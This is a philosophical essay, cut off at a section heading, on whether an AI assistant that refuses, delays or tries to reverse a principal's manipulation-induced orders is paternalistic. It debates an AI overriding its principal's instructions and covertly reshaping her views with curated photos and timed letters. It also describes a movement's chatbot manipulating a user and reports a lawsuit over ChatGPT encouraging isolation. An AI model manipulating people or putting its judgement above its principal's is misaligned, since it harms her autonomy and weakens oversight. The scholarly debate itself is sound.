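# When an AI Resists Values That a Third Party Instilled in Its Principal: Protection or Paternalism?

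## The problem: a changed principal and an AI that does not follow

Paternalism is interfering with a person for her own good without her consent. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in relation to governments, doctors and relatives. An AI that acts for someone raises a narrower version of the issue. Suppose a third party deliberately changes what that person values, and the AI then declines to act on the new values. The AI may be defending her autonomy or substituting its own judgement for hers. People who agree on all the facts of such a case can still disagree about which of these the AI is doing.

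This report concerns AI assistants, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) describes as artificial agents that people address in ordinary language and that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. An assistant's principal is the person on whose behalf and on whose instructions it acts. The problem arises when a third party deliberately changes the principal's expectations.

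### Ana and the movement

Ana is an invented principal. Her AI pays her rent, looks after her savings, sorts her messages and drafts replies to her family. Over three months she talks most evenings with a companion chatbot run by a movement that uses it to win people over. By the end of the third month the movement has won Ana over, and she orders her AI to give it her savings and to cut off her family. She is calm and has reasons ready. Ana now has induced values, which are values a person holds because a third party deliberately instilled them, by manipulation or by acting on the brain. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

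Another invented version of the case involves no chatbot. Ana has a deep brain stimulator, an implanted generator that sends electrical pulses to part of her brain. An attacker takes control of it and alters the settings until she wants what the movement wants. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, use "brainjacking" for unauthorised control of someone's electronic brain implant. They thought that interference with these generators would soon be possible, and that it could let third parties influence the circuits behind a person's thought, emotion and motivation. Loyalty to one particular movement is much more specific than a shift in mood or drive, so this version goes further than their warning. It is still useful because Ana's values change without anyone trying to persuade her.

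The chatbot version is closer to what people already report. Gabriel and colleagues include, among the possible harms of AI influence, an assistant that convinces a user to end valuable relationships. In November 2025, Landymore's *Bad Influence* reported on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged Zane Shamblin, 23, to cut himself off from family and friends in the weeks before his suicide. Ana's case also involves a third party with a purpose of its own.

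### Block, refuse, reverse

Ana's AI could resist at different moments, and what it would be doing to her differs a lot from one to the next.

The AI could block the influence by stopping the third party's message or signal before it changes Ana. For example, it might notice a pattern in the chatbot's messages in the second week and filter them out. In the variant, it would shut the attacker out of the stimulator before the new settings take hold. Ana still has her old values at this point, so the AI contradicts nothing she believes about money or family. But filtering the messages goes against her wish to keep talking to the chatbot, which she enjoys, and nobody has asked her whether she wants them filtered.

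The AI could refuse the instruction by declining or delaying an order that Ana gives because of her induced values. When she tells it to send the savings after the third month, it might not send them, or it might tell her it will wait two weeks. This leaves her new convictions unchanged. If she can make the transfer herself at the bank, the refusal is only an inconvenience, but if the AI holds the only credentials, she has lost the use of her own money.

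Or the AI could try to reverse the change in Ana's values. It might slip old family photographs into her morning summary, hold back her family's letters until an evening when she is lonely, and regularly show her arguments against the movement. The AI would then be trying to change Ana's mind itself, quite possibly with the methods the chatbot used. It could also attempt reversal openly, for example by suggesting that she talk to someone who has left the movement. In the stimulator variant, the categories can overlap. If the new values last only as long as the altered current does, then shutting the attacker out after her values have changed would both end the influence and undo its effect.

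A milder option is to tell Ana who runs the chatbot and what it seems to be doing, which leaves every decision with her. The hard cases arise when the AI has told her and she has not changed her mind.

### Paternalism, soft and hard

Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z if:

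1. Z, or its omission, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X acts without Y's consent;
3. X's only reason is the belief that Z will improve Y's welfare or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is an everyday case. It restricts a rider who would rather not wear one, it does so without his agreement, and its purpose is to protect his head. If its purpose were to spare other people the hospital bill, it would not meet the third condition.

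Dworkin finds the interference condition the trickiest. A wife hides her sleeping pills so that her husband, who may be suicidal, cannot take them. She acts without his consent and for his good, but it is unclear whether she limits his liberty or autonomy. A father who doubts one child's financial sense leaves the money to another child, to use in the first one's interest. This does not seem to be interference, since the first child had no legal claim to the money. Ana's savings are already hers, so her AI cannot defend itself by comparison with the father. An AI that only withholds its own labour is perhaps like the wife, while one that holds the only key to the account is more like a person who hides Ana's wallet. Omissions also count as interference, so the AI cannot defend itself by saying it did nothing.

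Dworkin's second condition is that the AI acts without Ana's consent. Deleting messages before she sees them meets this condition even though she never objects, because she has not consented if she does not know about it. The third condition concerns the AI's reason for acting. If it holds the transfer because her family lives on those savings, it is protecting the family, and its refusal is then not paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, or not purely so.

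*Internal and External Paternalism*, a philosophical paper on the concept, also gives a three-part definition, but its middle condition is looser than Dworkin's. The interference may go against the person's will, lack his consent, or run contrary to his values, preferences or desires. Suppose Ana had agreed a year ago to a cap on large transfers. Because of that earlier consent, the AI's refusal might not count as paternalism under Dworkin's definition. It would still count under the looser one, because it runs contrary to what she wants today. Dworkin thinks that the ordinary word may be too ill-defined for some moral questions and that one should choose the analysis most useful for the problem. So a judgment that the AI is or is not "paternalistic" settles less than it seems to unless the definition is given.

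People who accept some paternalism disagree about how much is permissible. Dworkin illustrates this with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge when nobody present speaks his language. A soft paternalist would stop him by force only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even in order to die, the soft paternalist would let him. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to stop him even then.

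In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) words the soft view more broadly, saying that paternalism can be justifiable only when the person's choice of the restricted action was not substantially voluntary. The two wordings have much the same implications for the man on the bridge, but they may differ for Ana. Under Dworkin's wording, her AI may pause to check that she understands what she is doing, and she will truthfully say that she does. Arneson's wording could allow her AI to keep refusing, provided that induced values make a choice less than substantially voluntary. Joel Feinberg, the philosopher most closely associated with soft paternalism, based his case on that idea of voluntariness.

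Another of Dworkin's distinctions, between weak and strong paternalism, shows why Ana's case is harder than the bridge case. A weak paternalist interferes only with means that defeat a person's own ends. He may restrain someone who jumps from a window believing he will float to the ground, but only a strong paternalist, who is willing to overrule ends as well, would restrain someone who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Ana has made no mistake about means, since the money will reach the movement and do what she now wants it to do. A weak paternalist therefore has no ground for stopping her unless there is something wrong with calling the new ends hers.

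*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on when AI systems benefit the people they serve, discusses a case close to Ana's. It describes an assistant steering someone back to her own goals and values as a form of "justified paternalism", and says such cases are likely to be rare. The person in that case has acted against values she still holds, whereas Ana is acting on values that have changed.

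### Are the new values Ana's?

Philosophers largely agree that brainwashing threatens personal autonomy but disagree about why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). On an internalist account, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection, whatever its origin; even an addict governs herself if she does not object to her addiction. On a historical account, the desire must also have come about in an acceptable way. Dworkin's work on autonomy takes the historical approach, since, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, he requires that a person's critical reflection be free from manipulation and coercion.

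Ana's composure is not enough to decide between them. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposed framework for governing human-like AI, points out that a user under coercion may state her decision firmly. It recommends looking at how she reached the decision: whether she had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own, and whether she could have disagreed. It also describes how warmth, the order in which things are presented, and gentle repetition can make one course of action feel like the user's own idea, without any false statements. Three months of evenings with a companion chatbot would allow plenty of time for this kind of influence.

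But if influence alone disqualified a value, nobody would have any values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews research on how schools, public health campaigns, gender and race relations and technical systems shape what people want, and concludes that systems which structure interaction are never neutral. Ana's family and her AI helped to form the values she held before she met the chatbot. The AI therefore needs a way to sort changes, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which asks which of a person's shifting moral preferences an AI should align to, offers a start. It suggests following "legitimate" changes, such as those that reflect well-formed preferences, and perhaps ignoring others, such as a judgement the person reached without weighing all the information in front of her. Ana's case is hard to judge by this test because she did deliberate for three months, but with a chatbot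 that aimed for a particular result.

### How the question arose for AI

The AI version of the problem owes much to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety and described it in posts in 2018. Machine-learning systems are known to fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make them go wrong, and when conditions drift from those they were trained in. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust.

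Dai then distinguished AIs that would corrupt human values unintentionally from those that would do it deliberately. A well-meaning AI might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, offer them pleasures as hard to resist as an addictive game, or produce philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Deliberate corruption comes from competition, because in a world of many AIs with different owners, each owner has a reason to use his AI to change other people's values to his advantage. Dai asked how anyone could defend against this deliberate kind of AI, of which Ana's chatbot is an example.

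Dai expected the attacker to have the easier job, because an attacker can measure success. The movement only has to check whether Ana has accepted its cause or started sending money. Her AI has no comparable measure, because it must distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knew how to specify the difference. It could cut off all outside contact, including contact with other people, who might be passing on the words of somebody else's AI, but Dai objected that this would greatly harm her moral development. He also noticed that such a defence favours people who are sure of a few simple values, because they can tell their AI to block anything that might change those values, while people who think they still have something to learn cannot.

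One AI safety researcher thought human values were less fragile than this, replying that explicit reasoning ought to let people detect when they face situations their intuitions can't handle. Dai granted that intuition and reasoning often check each other, and that this may protect people from other people much of the time, but he doubted it would protect them from a stronger optimiser.

The exchange also raised a conflict with corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction from the humans in charge of it. Many safety researchers want that trait, yet a fully corrigible AI would follow Ana wherever the movement led her. Another participant suggested that corrigibility and safety need not conflict if the AI answers to an idealised version of the human, or to the human in a safe environment. Ana's AI would then follow the instructions she would give if she were away from the chatbot,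 and would sometimes refuse the ones she actually gives.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists people using their AI agents to manipulate others among the field's current problems, and concludes that existing frameworks do not yet reliably distinguish helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation. In its example, an AI agent nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may serve her if her vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if the agent's main aim is to satisfy an insurer's compliance rule. A filter that read only the text of the message could not distinguish these cases, so an AI that screens Ana's mail this way may not protect her from manipulation.

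There are three main positions on whether Ana's AI is paternalistic when it resists. The first is that it is defending her, not being paternalistic, because the order to give away her savings carries out the movement's will rather than her own. The second is that it is paternalistic whatever the movement did, because it puts its own judgement above the present will of a competent adult. Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, and other "rational will" theorists think this is what makes paternalism wrong. The third position is that the answer depends on what the AI stops and when. Blocking a hidden influence in the second week may protect Ana, but working to undo convictions she has since made her own may impose on her.

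## The view that it is defence, not paternalism

People who hold this view do not have to show that the movement is bad, or that Ana will one day regret her gift. They argue in three steps:

1. Paternalism overrides a person's own will.
2. A will that someone else has installed in her is not, in the relevant sense, her own.
3. An AI that resists the installed will therefore overrides the installer and not her.

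Joel Feinberg's work on paternalism supports the claim about what paternalism overrides. The claim about installed wills rests on historical accounts of autonomy, mainly those of the philosophers John Christman and Alfred Mele.

### Feinberg on choices that are nobody's

Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, asked when a state may forbid conduct to protect the person who engages in it. He gave the soft paternalist answer, but doubted that soft paternalism is paternalistic in any clear sense, because the law's concern would be only whether the person's choice is "truly his", not whether it is wise or safe. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg preferred to call himself a soft antipaternalist.

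Feinberg argued that protecting a man from what other people choose to do to him is not paternalism in the objectionable sense, and that a nonvoluntary choice is similar. It is no one's genuine choice, so it is "no less foreign to him" than someone else's choice would be. Pope (2010), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, gives the example of someone who is about to eat an apple without knowing that it is poisoned, and is stopped by the only person who knows. He wanted to eat an apple but not a poisoned one, so the interference has prevented nothing he wanted to do. Ana does want to do what she is about to do, so her case resembles his only if that desire is foreign to her.

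Another of Feinberg's distinctions helps the defenders more directly. Suppose A sells B a harmful drug. If B genuinely consents, only a paternalist would stop the sale. If B's consent is not genuine, A is wronging B, and the law can stop A under the ordinary principle against harming others, without appealing to paternalism. Similarly, if Ana's consent is not genuine, the AI that holds back her savings is stopping the movement from taking money it has no right to, just as a bank that refuses a forged cheque does not override the account holder. The comparison is harder to apply here because Ana herself insists that her consent is genuine.

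Feinberg saw that an interference aimed at one party can also restrict the other. A usury law punishes the lender, but it also prevents the borrower from getting a loan they wanted. So the defenders cannot answer the charge of paternalism just by pointing out that their target is the movement. They also need the claim that Ana's consent is not genuine, which depends on the claim about installed wills.

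Feinberg was also writing about criminal law. Arneson could not find that Feinberg took a position on whether a private individual may act for paternalistic reasons, for example by exaggerating the dangers of smoking to a friend. The defenders are therefore extending the argument themselves when they apply it to an AI, though English judges have reasoned similarly when making orders to "liberate" the autonomy of adults under someone else's pressure.

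### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. In Arneson's summary, a choice is less than fully voluntary if the person makes it under coercion, because of a mistake about a relevant fact, in an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, through bad reasoning, or without careful consideration. Feinberg's own list also includes subtle manipulation, such as subliminal and post-hypnotic suggestion. Ana does well on most of these counts, since nobody is threatening her, she is calm, and she has thought about the gift for weeks. She does less well on manipulation. An attacker's signals to a brain stimulator are quite like post-hypnotic suggestion, though three months of conversation are only partly like it.

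Few choices are perfectly voluntary, so Feinberg asked only that a choice be voluntary enough before others have to leave it alone. The more serious the harm a person risks, and the harder it is to undo, the more voluntary he thought the choice must be.

Suppose that on the same evening Ana tells her AI to send the movement £20 a month, to send it all her savings, and to send her family a letter breaking off contact. The £20 is a small loss and she can cancel the payment at any time, so a modest degree of voluntariness is enough and the AI should set it up. The savings are a large loss that the movement is unlikely to return, so the AI may require a much higher degree of voluntariness. The letter falls between the two, since she could apologise later, though perhaps not to a parent who is very ill.

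This is sensible caution, but it fits badly with the claim that the AI is only defending Ana's will. All three orders come from the same induced loyalty, so the order about the £20 is no more her own than the order about her savings. An AI that lets one order through and stops another seems to be responding to how much she stands to lose. That would be concern for her welfare against her wishes, which the defenders said the AI was not acting on. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, accuses Feinberg of stretching soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism, and a threshold that rises with the stakes is one way that could happen.

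The defenders can answer that a bank asks for more proof of identity before a large withdrawal than before a small one. It does so because a mistake about a large withdrawal costs more, not because it thinks small withdrawals are more authentic. In the same way, Ana's AI is unsure whose will is behind a transfer, and it should be surer before it sends everything she has. I think this answer is right, but only while the AI is uncertain. Once it is certain that the loyalty is induced, its only reason to let the £20 through is that Ana would lose little by it.

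Feinberg's approach also rules out two easy arguments for refusing. The AI cannot justify refusing on the ground that Ana will be grateful in a year. Arneson gives the example of young smokers who know that older people tend to regret having started. Their later regret gives a soft paternalist no ground for a ban, because voluntariness concerns the quality of the choice when it is made. The AI also cannot justify refusing by how strange the gift is. In a note to *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg points out that perfectly rational people can have desires that others, equally rational, find unreasonable, so one unreasonable desire is hardly strong evidence that someone is irrational in general.

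The AI has more room to intervene when a desire depends on a false belief. Arneson notes that a factual error can sustain even a basic desire, so that the desire would disappear if the error were corrected. On Feinberg's view, one may then restrict the person until someone can correct the error. If Ana's loyalty depends on believing that her companion is an independent friend, the AI may hold the transfer while it shows her who runs the chatbot. If she is just as loyal after learning this, the AI can no longer hold the transfer on that ground.

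### Is a nonvoluntary choice really foreign?

Arneson thinks Feinberg exaggerated when he called nonvoluntary choices foreign. He describes a man who decides on impulse to race his car along a foggy, windy road. The choice scores low on Feinberg's scale of voluntariness because the man has not considered it carefully. But he may be an impetuous person who likes being one. In that case the choice is in character and still his own, even if he made it badly, and he will be indignant if anyone stops him.

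Arneson adds that Feinberg's view is undermined by his favourite comparison, between a person's authority over her life and a nation's sovereignty. A nation may base its policies on delusions without giving its neighbours any right to send in troops. If sovereignty protects a nation's foolish decisions, Arneson asks, why should a person's sovereignty protect only her sufficiently voluntary ones?

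Both objections are good against Feinberg's general claim, but Ana's defenders can give up most of that claim. The driver's impetuousness is a long-standing part of his character, whereas Ana's loyalty is three months old and the movement set out to produce it. In the analogy with nations, her case is more like a government installed by a foreign power than one that mismanages the economy. Outsiders who refuse to deal with a puppet government are not obviously violating the country's sovereignty, and may be respecting it. But a puppet government and the people it rules are different human beings, while Ana is one person, so the AI has no separate Ana to deal with instead. The defenders still have to explain how Ana can have a desire, and fully support it, without it being her own.

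### Christman's test

An internalist account will not give them that explanation, because Ana is glad to be loyal. They need a historical account, and Pugh and colleagues name Christman and Mele among the philosophers who hold one.

Christman's version, published in 1991 and later revised, takes the history into account through the person's own attitude to it. Roughly, a desire is hers if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her reflection must be minimally rational, free of self-deception and not inhibited by anything. In the revised version, she considers how she came by the desire and asks herself whether she feels alienated from it. So Ana's loyalty is her own unless, thinking clearly, she would reject it on learning that the movement had used a chatbot to produce it.

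This standard suits the defenders because it is Ana's own, and the AI does not judge whether the movement deserves the money. The standard also explains why most influence is harmless. Ana may have learned from her parents to be careful with money, and on reflection she would probably not mind that they influenced her.

In practice, though, somebody has to estimate what Ana would think. The AI will draw on years of records from before she met the chatbot, so it will largely be modelling the old Ana, who would presumably be appalled. The estimate also depends on how the AI describes the history. "A movement used a machine to recruit you" and "you were lonely, and someone talked to you every evening about things that mattered" may both be true, and she may well react differently to them. The legal precedent for deciding on someone's behalf in this way is the doctrine of *parens patriae*, under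 which the state acts as guardian of people who cannot look after their own interests and decides for them as they would if they were of sound mind. But Feinberg stressed that the doctrine can be applied by force only to people who are literally incapable of deciding, not to disturbed people whose intellect is unimpaired, and Ana is even further from incapacity than they are.

The obvious alternative to an estimate is to tell Ana and see whether she changes her mind. The AI has told her, and she has not. A critic will say that she has now passed the test. The defenders reply that she has passed only if nothing distorted her reflection, and that a person who still talks to the chatbot every evening is not reflecting freely. That is a fair point, and it suggests asking her again after a few weeks away from the chatbot, if she agrees to the break. If she gives the same answer, the defenders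 should accept it as evidence. If they count every answer in the movement's favour as proof of distortion, no answer Ana could give would matter, and they are no longer applying her own standard.

A worse problem arises if the manipulation left Ana unable to shed the loyalty and also changed what she thinks of manipulation. Suppose that, on learning the whole story, she says she was lost before and is grateful that somebody took the trouble. Her present values determine how she judges the process that produced them, so she passes Christman's test because the manipulation succeeded. If a clumsier movement had left some of her old values in place, she would have failed it. Christman can respond that a process also inhibits reflection if it leaves someone unable to judge it critically. That gives the right result, but someone must first work out, independently of Ana's reaction, which processes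 do this.

### Mele's Ann and Beth

Mele makes that independent judgement central to his account. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extraordinarily hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else, and she developed her values by herself over many years. Beth is just as able but cares about other things too, and publishes less. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he has psychologists find out what drives Ann. Brainwashers then secretly give Beth the same values overnight and erase those that competed with them. Beth wakes up wanting to work as Ann does, and when she examines her new priorities, she endorses them wholeheartedly.

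Ann and Beth now have the same psychology in the respects that matter, so an internalist has to give the same verdict on both. It would be very odd to say that Ann does not govern herself, so the internalist would probably have to say that Beth governs herself too. Mele thinks that Ann holds her values autonomously and Beth does not, and since their present minds do not differ in any relevant way, the difference must lie in their histories.

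He then states what went wrong in Beth's case. In slightly simplified form, a person is compelled to have a value, and so does not hold it autonomously, if:

1. she came to have it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life;
2. as a result, she is practically unable to shed it, which means to get rid of it or substantially weaken it;
3. she did not arrange the bypassing herself;
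4. she neither has nor had other values that would support her identifying with it, leaving aside any that the same sort of bypassing gave her and that she cannot shed either.

The capacities are the ones a person uses to assess her values and change or keep them, and they can be fairly modest. The clause about arranging the bypassing makes an exception for someone who hires a hypnotist to rid her of a craving. The last clause makes an exception for someone whose earlier outlook already favoured the new value.

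Beth's gratitude does not help her meet this standard. If the brainwashers made her delighted with what they did, her delight is another value that they gave her and she cannot shed, so the last clause excludes it. Mele thus avoids the result that better manipulation produces more genuine values. The standard also doesn't require anyone to guess what an undistorted Ana would say, although the AI does have to find out a good deal about what happened to Ana.

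The stimulator version of Ana's case fits these conditions closely. Pugh and colleagues suggest that a hacker with detailed knowledge of a patient might use reinforcement learning to "train" the patient to do or avoid certain things. Such training bypasses the patient's assessment of reasons. If Ana cannot shed the loyalty while the attacker controls the current, did not ask for any of it, and had nothing in her earlier outlook that favoured the movement, then she is in Beth's position.

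The chatbot case is much less clear. Ana listened to arguments, asked questions and thought about the answers, so the movement used her capacities at least as much as it bypassed them. Warmth and repetition may have influenced her more than the arguments did, but an AI would have trouble measuring how much each contributed. She may also be able to give up her loyalty, since people do leave movements. Perhaps she had wanted for years to belong to something larger than her job, in which case an older value of her own supports the new one.

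The defenders can rightly say that Mele offers a sufficient condition for compulsion, not a complete theory of it, so a value that escapes one clause may still fail to be autonomous. But they still have no positive argument in the more likely version of the case. They could turn to a more modest account from medical ethics. Pugh and colleagues report that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress do not require autonomous decisions to come from authentic desires, because they think this would make autonomy too hard to achieve. They require that a person decide intentionally, with substantial understanding, and without controlling influences such as coercion, manipulation and deception. That would disqualify a gift that Ana makes while the chatbot is manipulating her. It would less clearly disqualify one she makes a month after the last conversation, when the manipulation is over and only the values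 remain.

### From "not her will" to "the AI may stop her"

If the defenders are right that Ana's loyalty is not her own, stopping her would not override her own will. That removes one objection to stopping her, but it does not entitle her AI to do so. Correctly working out that the movement had manipulated Ana would not give a neighbour the right to keep her bank card.

Pope regards soft paternalism as morally uncontroversial, yet he makes a similar point about all principles that permit limits on liberty. Each gives a relevant reason to interfere, but that reason may be too weak to decide the case. Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann (2013), in *Governing [through] Autonomy*, observe that legal philosophers have mostly criticised hard paternalism, and they turn to the moral and legal limits of the soft kind. For hard paternalism, Pope's dissertation requires, among other things, strong evidence,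 a significant harm, a high probability of success, and no less restrictive alternative that is morally preferable. It would be strange if an AI could skip all of these conditions by classifying Ana's will as foreign. If that classification were mistaken, she would be worse off than under open paternalism, because the AI would not even count her protests as a reason against interfering.

The defenders have three reasonable replies. First, Ana appointed the AI, unlike the neighbour, to look after her money, which gives it some standing to question an order that seems to come from someone else's influence. Second, declining an order takes less justification than seizing the card, though this hardly helps an AI that holds the only credentials. Third, wrongly waiting two weeks would only delay the movement's money, while wrongly paying at once would probably lose Ana her savings for good.

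The third reply supports a delay, and Pope allows temporary interference to establish whether a choice is voluntary. But such a delay must be able to end. For the man on the damaged bridge, it can end once he answers one question. In Ana's case, the AI already knows that she understands the transfer. The remaining question is whether her values count as her own, and philosophers have spent several decades on that general question without settling it. If the AI is allowed to hold the money until the question is settled, it could hold it forever. So it would need to say in advance what it is waiting for, such as a conversation between Ana and someone outside the movement, and then make the transfer if she has that conversation and still wants to give.

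In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg gave paternalistic reasons no weight against a person's autonomy, so the verdict depended entirely on whether her choice was voluntary enough. Two years later, as Pope recounts, he conceded that such reasons have some weight, though rarely if ever enough to override autonomy. On the later view, whether the AI's refusal is paternalistic does not fully settle whether it is justified.

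Mele's theory also raises a problem for the AI that defends Ana. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, use his account to argue that a robot's engineered history would undermine its autonomy, even if it had every capacity that people usually require of a moral agent. By the same reasoning, the standards that Ana's AI applies to her are its developer's rather than its own, so resisting the movement might replace one outsider's will with another's. The defenders can answer that a lock has no autonomy either and still protects the person who fitted it. This answer works if the AI is holding Ana's money to a rule that came from her, such as a limit she once set on large transfers. If the rule came from the developer, the AI has overridden the movement but has not yet returned the decision to Ana.

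## The view that it is still paternalism

People who call the AI's refusal paternalistic may still think the movement wronged Ana badly and should have to return whatever it gets from her. They deny only that this wrong gives her AI a say over her savings. Their reasons come from four sources: Harry Frankfurt's theory of what makes a desire a person's own, definitions of paternalism based on the interferer's attitude, Isaiah Berlin's warning about "real" selves, and the law on agents who carry out instructions. A reader can reject one of these and still accept the others.

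### Frankfurt: endorsement is enough

The philosopher Frankfurt gave the most influential internalist account, and Cyr quotes its main passages in *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists*. On Frankfurt's view, a person who identifies with the desires that move her is morally responsible for what she does, however she came to identify with them. He later added that she must be wholeheartedly behind the desire and that it must be fairly well integrated with the rest of her psychology. Without that integration, the desire is not genuinely hers.

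Ana clearly meets the wholeheartedness condition, but whether she meets the integration condition depends on the details. If she orders her AI to cut off her family but keeps asking whether her mother has written, her new loyalty is poorly integrated with her other attachments, and even a follower of Frankfurt could doubt that the order is fully her own. If her friendships, plans and daily habits now all center on the movement, that doubt disappears.

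When other philosophers pressed Frankfurt on manipulation, he wrote in 2002 that even if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is responsible for the choices that follow from it. He reasoned that circumstances beyond our control form all of us, and sometimes change us radically. He thought it made no difference whether those circumstances were natural forces or another person's designs. On this view, there is no truer Ana for the AI to obey, and an AI that refuses her order is refusing Ana herself.

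Gary Watson, another internalist, gave compatibilists an argument for accepting this result. Compatibilists believe that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Whatever conditions a compatibilist sets for free action, people could meet them in a deterministic world. A powerful enough being could create such a world on purpose, and the people in it would still meet the conditions. So a compatibilist cannot say that being the product of someone's design always rules out being free.

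Mele's reply uses a different Beth from the philosopher with the ambitious dean. This Beth is one of the kindest people alive, and she became so through her own efforts. Chuck enjoys killing people, and he also shaped himself, training himself out of guilt and squeamishness. One night a team of psychologists erases Beth's values and implants Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over, sees that the desire fits all her other values, and kills him that afternoon. The next night the psychologists restore her old values.

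Beth meets both of Frankfurt's conditions, so Frankfurt has to say that she is responsible for the killing, and just as responsible as Chuck would be. That conclusion is very hard to accept. Historical theorists can say that Chuck made himself what he is and Beth did not.

Cyr defends internalism but distinguishes whether someone is responsible from how responsible she is. He thinks Beth is responsible, but less so than Chuck, because she had the bad luck to acquire her murderous character without any control over it, while Chuck worked to acquire his. If owning a value works the same way, Ana's order is hers, but less fully than one based on values she had developed over many years. That would be enough for the critics' objection, because the AI would still be overriding something that belongs to her, but it would also give the AI's defenders a reason to give her order less weight.

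Frankfurt and Cyr are writing about responsibility, so the critics still need to show that being responsible for a decision gives Ana the right to make it. That step is plausible, because if Ana's mother may blame her for the letter breaking off contact, it would be odd to add that Ana never really decided to send it. But someone can be responsible for a decision that others may rightly interfere with. For example, a man may be fully to blame for a reckless bet that his friends were right to delay.

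The stimulator version causes Frankfurt more trouble. Suppose the attacker can switch Ana's whole outlook on and off, as the psychologists did with Beth's. An AI that obeyed every wholehearted and well-integrated desire would have to send the money on Monday, even though Ana would predictably be horrified on Tuesday. Anyone who controlled the settings would in effect control the account. A follower of Frankfurt can accept the AI locking the attacker out, but not holding the transfer in the meantime. Frankfurt's view is much easier to accept in the chatbot version, where Ana's loyalty has grown over months and lasted after she learned who was behind it.

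### Definitions that turn on the interferer's attitude

Dworkin's definition requires an interference with Ana's liberty or autonomy. Two other philosophers, Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong, define paternalism mainly by what the interferer thinks of the other person's judgement. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, sets out Shiffrin's version. Slightly simplified, A acts paternalistically towards B if A's act or omission:

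1. aims to affect B, or the area in which B is entitled to act;
2. puts A's judgement or agency in the place of B's;
3. concerns B's own interests, or other matters that are legitimately under B's control;
4. rests on A's view that A's judgement or agency on those matters is, or is likely to be, better than B's in some respect.

Shiffrin's definition of paternalism covers only the treatment of competent adults, so a father who keeps his ten-year-old away from a very loud concert is not being paternalistic in her sense.

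None of the four conditions depends on whether A is right. Suppose the AI is right that the movement manipulated Ana, that the money will be wasted, and that she will be miserable within a year. It still substitutes its judgement for hers on a matter that is hers to control, because it thinks its own judgement is better. Refusing in order to protect her family may not count as paternalism under Dworkin's definition, but it can still meet Shiffrin's third condition, because it is for Ana to decide who benefits from her savings.

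Quong's definition requires a more specific motive but allows a wider range of means. Billingham (2017) reports in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism* that, on this definition, A acts paternalistically when A tries to improve B's welfare or good in a particular situation because of a negative judgement about B's ability to advance it herself. In one of Quong's examples, a woman offers to take her boyfriend to his favourite restaurant if he finishes his conference paper, because she thinks he will otherwise watch football. Her offer is paternalistic even though it takes nothing away from him and gives him an extra option. The same would be true of an AI that never blocked the transfer but offered Ana a free holiday if she waited a month.

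The AI might object that it doesn't doubt Ana's abilities and only predicts that she will choose badly while she is under the chatbot's influence. Billingham discusses a similar objection by the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, who distinguished people's capacities from their dispositions. Billingham answers that Quong's "capacity" covers dispositions too. The boyfriend is able to finish his paper, but the offer is still paternalistic because his girlfriend expects him to give in to temptation.

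A defender of the AI will attack the second of Shiffrin's conditions. If the new values are the movement's, the AI is replacing the movement's judgement and not Ana's, so the argument from definitions needs Frankfurt's account, or some other, on which the values are hers. But the critics can also examine the AI's reasons for resisting. Suppose the chatbot had manipulated Ana into saving more for her pension. If the AI would have carried out that order without complaint, it objects to what she has chosen, not to where the choice came from, and is acting on a judgement about her good, as Shiffrin and Quong say a paternalist does. An AI that would have questioned the pension order just as firmly has a better claim to be resisting only the movement.

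Even if the AI is acting paternalistically, it may not be acting wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether "paternalism" is a descriptive or a normative term, and Groll quotes Dworkin's advice to define a concept in non-normative terms if possible. Quong thinks paternalism is only prima facie wrong. It treats an adult as unable to plan, revise and pursue her own idea of a good life, but other considerations can outweigh that objection. Some would say that even this is too strict. Everyone makes mistakes about their own good, and correctly noticing one of Ana's may not insult her.

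Groll thinks paternalism wrongs people because they have not authorised it. He imagines Fatima, who is losing her hearing at loud concerts, and her friend Rob, who hides his own car keys so that she cannot borrow the car and go. The keys are his, so he violates none of her property rights. Groll thinks he still wrongs her, because competent people have a right to be the only ones who act solely, or overridingly, for their own good. Other people need authorisation, which they can usually presume when they give a present or arrange a surprise party. An AI that withholds only its own labour is in Rob's position, so the fact that Ana can still go to the bank is not a complete defence. The AI would have a better defence if it could show that Ana had asked it to question orders like this one, though she may reply that she has now withdrawn the request.

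### Berlin on "real" selves

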